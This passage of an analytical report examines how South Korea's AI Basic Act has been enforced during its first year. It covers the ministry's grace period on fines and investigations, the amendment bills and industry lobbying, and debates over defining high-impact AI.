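- lowering the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations
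- deleting the exceptions to investigations, which the Commission said had no basis in the Act

The statement objects that the decree had already relaxed companies' responsibilities below the level set by the Act. It does not discuss the start date, but a suspension would have removed most of the responsibilities that remained. Companies said they needed more time to prepare for regulation of their AI systems, but employers were already using those systems to assess job applicants, including those they rejected.

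By 6 January 2026, when her party was in government, Hwang had dropped the demand for suspension, at least in public. At a discussion she hosted with Startup Alliance, she acknowledged companies' concerns and promised improvements after the Act took effect, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act*. The Assembly had not passed her bill when the duties began. By mid-2026, the debate had moved from the rules' start date to their content. Lawmakers introduced nine more amendment bills between late June and early August, and none of those that 안 describes would suspend the duties.

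### Bae's post of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed pacing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety measures could catch up. Bae answered in his post four days later that AI needs "speed responsibility" instead of a slower pace, meaning that safeguards should advance as quickly as the technology.

Bae mainly argued that slowing down means something different for a country that is already ahead than for one that must catch up and create new markets at the same time. 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*, interpreted Bae's post as a formal statement of his position as the official in charge of AI policy. Bae also warned that a gap in frontier AI would affect the economy and national security, while accepting that the risks of high-impact AI were serious and hard to predict. But every country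 behind the leaders can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the leaders have less reason to slow down.

The post is about how fast laboratories should develop AI, not when the Act should take effect. The duties had already applied for almost eight months. Telling users that a chatbot is AI does not limit how quickly anyone can train a new model, so Bae could oppose a slowdown without wanting to delay the law. Hwang had cited the need to catch up as a reason to suspend companies' duties, while Bae cited it as a reason to keep developing AI. In the passages that 안 quotes, Bae mentioned the Act only in a list of government projects, alongside the country's own foundation model and a planned frontier model.

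## The grace period on fines and the first year in force

The grace period is a ministry policy that the Act does not mention. KLRI's list of the Act's articles includes one on investigations and one on fines, but none on postponing either. The ministry announced the terms in press releases, and MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026) summarises the official statement of 21 January 2026. The ministry therefore kept its legal powers but chose not to use most of them, and no article of the Act would protect a company if the ministry started using them again.

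The grace period began on 22 January 2026, when the Act's duties took effect, and lasts at least one year. It suspends administrative fines and most fact-finding investigations. According to Shin & Kim, the ministry will investigate only in very exceptional circumstances, such as serious social issues involving loss of life or human rights violations. The ministry does not appear to have published criteria for these cases, so it will have to judge each one as it arises. The International Trade Administration reads the exception as covering fines too, whereas Shin & Kim mention only investigations.

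Companies still have all their duties during the grace period. The ministry said in September 2025 that it could still issue corrective orders, but Shin & Kim's note of February 2026 counts them as part of the suspension. The difference is small in practice because an order normally follows an investigation. If the ministry does open an exceptional investigation, the announced terms don't seem to stop it from ordering a company to fix or suspend a service.

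### How the terms grew

Before Bae arrived, the ministry was already looking for ways to limit its power to investigate. In the first half of 2025 it said it might add exceptions through the decree, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*, which warned that a single investigation could cripple an AI start-up.

The ministry first offered the grace period on 8 September without setting its length, and planned to respond to violations with corrective orders and administrative guidance, Asia Business Daily reported. At a briefing nine days later, it set the minimum at one year. Investigations would still be possible, and the period might vary by industry and company size, according to the newspaper.

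Bae discussed the policy on 29 October, at the Assembly's annual audit. Hwang Jung-a, whose April bill would have suspended most of the duties until 2029, asked for about three years without investigations or fines for ventures and start-ups. The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon* quotes his replies. He said the government was considering a grace period on fines of "more than one year", which is probably the same Korean phrase that other reports translate as "at least one year". On investigations, he acknowledged that start-ups felt significant pressure and said the government was considering a grace period for these too. He did not commit to either, but his answer on investigations went beyond what his ministry had offered in September.

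In January, two days before the Act took effect, Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry's deputy minister for AI policy, briefed reporters. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that the ministry would neither investigate nor impose sanctions for at least a year. Officials added that they might extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions. The ministry did not grant the three years Hwang wanted, but it suspended most investigations for companies of every size.

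### A chatbot without a notice

Suppose a Korean company launches a shopping assistant in February 2026. The assistant runs on generative AI that the company built, answers customers under a human name and never tells them that it is AI. The exception for obvious uses of AI does not apply, because nothing in the name or on the screen shows that the assistant is AI. The company therefore violates Article 31 from the first day, even if the grace period on fines applies.

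| Event | Without the grace period | With the grace period |
|---|---|---|
| A customer complains | The ministry can investigate, demand material and inspect the company | The ministry normally offers guidance and does not investigate |
| The ministry confirms that the notice is missing | It can fine the company up to 30 million won and order it to add a notice | It normally imposes no fine |
| The company ignores an order | It risks a fine for that too | There is normally no order to ignore |
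| The chatbot plays a part in a customer's death | The ministry can use all the powers above | The ministry can investigate and probably issue an order; accounts differ on fines |

Jie writes that fines follow only when a company ignores a corrective order, but the Act also allows a fine for a missing notice without such an order. Jie may have been describing how the ministry intends to proceed once it starts enforcing the Act.

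The maximum fine is negligible for a company with annual revenue of a trillion won, but for a start-up with revenue of 500 million won it would be 6% of revenue. Suspending fines therefore helps very small firms but makes almost no difference to large ones, which have more reason to fear an investigation or an order to suspend a service.

If the assistant still has no notice when the grace period ends, the company will be breaking the law and the ministry could then fine it. The ministry does not seem to have said whether it would also fine companies for what they did during the grace period. A cautious company would add the notice now, which only requires a sentence on the opening screen.

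### The critics and the ministry's answers

In the autumn of 2025, when the ministry still planned to investigate companies, Kyoungsic Min argued that the grace period amounted to a moratorium. The criticism fits the January terms better, since they suspended most investigations as well as fines. Min expects meaningful oversight of AI to come from the Personal Information Protection Act, which already has a strong enforcement agency. That may be right for systems that misuse personal data, but the act would presumably do little for a customer whose only complaint is that a company didn't tell her she was talking to an AI.

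The ministry's officials do not dispute that enforcement is lenient. In September 2025, one said the rules were meant as a guide to help the industry adapt, not "to punish". In January, Kim Kyeong-man defended the Act as an unfinished law, saying, "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going." This is a reasonable defence of starting with an imperfect law, but it does not address Min's objection that breaking it has almost no consequences in the meantime.

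The ministry largely accepted the companies' complaint about damage to their reputations when it suspended most investigations. Kim Kyeong-man also acknowledged smaller firms' worries and promised to work through problems with them at the ministry's help desk. Some of the risk to reputations remains, because the ministry can still investigate after a death or a human rights violation, when publicity would be worst.

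The grace period also does not make unclear rules any clearer. Choi Kyung-jin, the Gachon University professor who had wanted an Act with only the essential provisions, said, "What is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation." In Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he singled out the definition of high-impact AI, which he thinks confuses high impact with high risk. He wanted debate on amending the Act to start on the day it took effect.

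Civic groups had objected in December even to the decree's narrow exceptions to investigations. Their objection applies more strongly to the grace period, which goes much further. The ministry responds that it regulates only as much as necessary and can still investigate the gravest cases, but it has to hear about a case before it can investigate. It will probably hear about a death, but an applicant rejected by a hiring system may never learn that AI was involved and so have no reason to complain. Without routine investigations, the ministry is unlikely to find such cases itself.

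### Questions to the help desk

The Korea Software Industry Association runs the AI Basic Act Help Desk for the ministry. By late September 2026 the desk had received 461 online enquiries, nearly half of them about transparency and 117 about whether a system counted as high-impact, according to 조. That is about 13 enquiries a week for a law that covers the whole economy. Weekly consultations had fallen to a third by the end of March, according to a ZDNet Korea headline listed with 이's article on the study group. Companies may have found their answers, or they may have felt less urgency once they knew that nobody would fine them.

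Critics often complain that operators have little reason to choose invisible watermarks, because they must still tell users that AI made the output. A legal expert quoted by 조 would place the duty on AI model developers, since they are the ones technically able to embed such marks.

In the same article, Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, raises the more basic problem that whether a system's effect is "significant" depends partly on who is judging. He therefore wants the test set out in the Act or another binding rule rather than in a ministry notice. This would give companies more certainty but make the test slower to change.

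As far as public reports show, the ministry had opened no investigation under the Act, issued no corrective order and imposed no fine by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the ministry had promised to take almost none of these steps. Nobody seems to have published a count of the AI services that carry the required notice.

The ministry published a draft notice on the duties of high-impact operators in March and one on safety for the largest systems in July, but had finalised neither by 29 October, according to 박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의*. The grace period was meant to give companies time to prepare, but they spent at least nine months of it without final standards for these duties.

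### Amendments to the Act

The December 2025 amendment took effect in two stages. Changes that needed no further rules applied from 22 January 2026, and the rest from 21 July. The July changes require public bodies to consider AI products and services first when making purchases. They also provide support for "AI-vulnerable groups", people who have difficulty using AI. In the May 2026 draft decree, these groups included job seekers, farmers, fishers, women returning to work after a career break and employees of small firms outside the capital region, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

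Another amendment passed in October 2026. It requires projects such as government-funded ones to use a national platform called AI Hub to share the training data they produce, as 이 (2026) reports in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과*. Both amendments mainly expand state support for AI, and neither appears to change companies' duties or the fines. In July, companies were still asking for clearer criteria for high-impact AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026).

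The nine bills that lawmakers introduced over the summer would loosen some duties and add others. 안 describes a Democratic Party bill that would drop the labelling duty when AI only helps with simple edits, such as correcting colours or generating a background. Another Democratic bill would make operators define in advance what an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, may do. A People Power Party bill would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security. The small Progressive Party wants to classify AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact. This would help people already in a job, because the Act's list includes hiring but not what happens to employees afterwards. By 7 August, seven of the nine bills had reached the science committee.

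### The ministry's own reform

At the end of March 2026, two months after the Act took effect, the ministry set up a 50-person study group with separate divisions for academics and legal experts, industry, and civil society. In September a smaller team began turning the group's discussions into draft articles, with help from outside experts. An official at the National Information Society Agency, which runs the work, told 이 that where the divisions disagree sharply, the team may write two versions of an article instead of forcing a compromise. That would show the disagreement openly, but it would leave the hardest choices to the ministry and the Assembly. The ministry planned to present its reforms in the last quarter of 2026.

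On 29 October the Federation of Korean Industries, the main lobby for large companies, announced it had sent the ministry 19 requests. The first concerned AI that a company builds for its own staff. The decree already exempts purely internal uses from notices and labels, but the Act is unclear on whether the company is an AI business operator. The question is harder when several affiliates of one business group share a system, because each is a separate legal entity.

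The federation also wanted to divide duties according to what each company does. It argued that a firm that turns another company's general office tool into a high-impact service should manage the risk. It asked the ministry to stop requiring operators of high-impact AI to publish their safety measures, and to start requiring developers to give that information to the companies deploying their systems. At present, developers need only make an effort to do so. Requiring developers to share the information is sensible, because a deployer cannot explain a system it knows little about. Dropping the publication requirement would leave the public with less information, and developers can share documents with deployers without that change.

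The federation seems right about generative AI. The Act defines it as AI that produces output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. Read literally, this might cover a program that predicts a probability or calculates a score, which would then need notices and labels. The federation wanted to limit the definition to AI made to produce things like text, pictures and video. It also wanted clear examples of drug research tools that do not count as high-impact. None of the requests 박 describes is for a longer grace period, so large companies seem to care more about what the rules require than about when fines begin.

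On 6 November the national AI strategy committee adopted principles for all future AI legislation. Members of the Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the entire previous four-year term, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). The committee wants ministries to amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before they propose new ones. It also prefers clarifying companies' existing duties to adding new ones. It would still legislate quickly if misuse of AI put people's lives or basic rights at real risk and existing law could not deal with it.

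The committee plans a separate law for defence and national security, an exception to the preference for existing laws, because the AI Basic Act does not cover them. Bae's predecessor had suggested such a law in December 2024. Bae attended the November meeting but did not mention the grace period in the remarks that 김 quotes, which were about connecting government policy to large investment projects and developing world-class AI.

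Ten days later, at an event in Seoul, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said there is no adequate procedure for deciding who is responsible, or for compensating the victim, when an AI agent acts by itself and causes an accident, according to 김. Clearer duties alone would not close this gap. The drafting team is looking at agents, although the law it started from was written mainly for systems that produce content or help someone make a decision.

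### After January 2027

The ministry appears not to have announced by early December 2026 whether it would extend the grace period. The period is "at least one year" with no end date, so it presumably continues after 22 January 2027 until the ministry ends it. Officials said in September 2025 that the ministry might treat industries and company sizes differently, so it could also end the period in stages.

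An extension looks likely. Besides the two unfinished notices, the ministry is revising its guideline on high-impact AI. It aims to finish the revision in January 2027, and in the first half of that year at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). If the ministry starts imposing fines in January and the guideline is late, it could use criteria it is about to replace to fine a company for failing to tell users about high-impact AI. It has less reason to wait with ordinary chatbots, whose operators already know they must tell users about the AI, so it could enforce that duty first.
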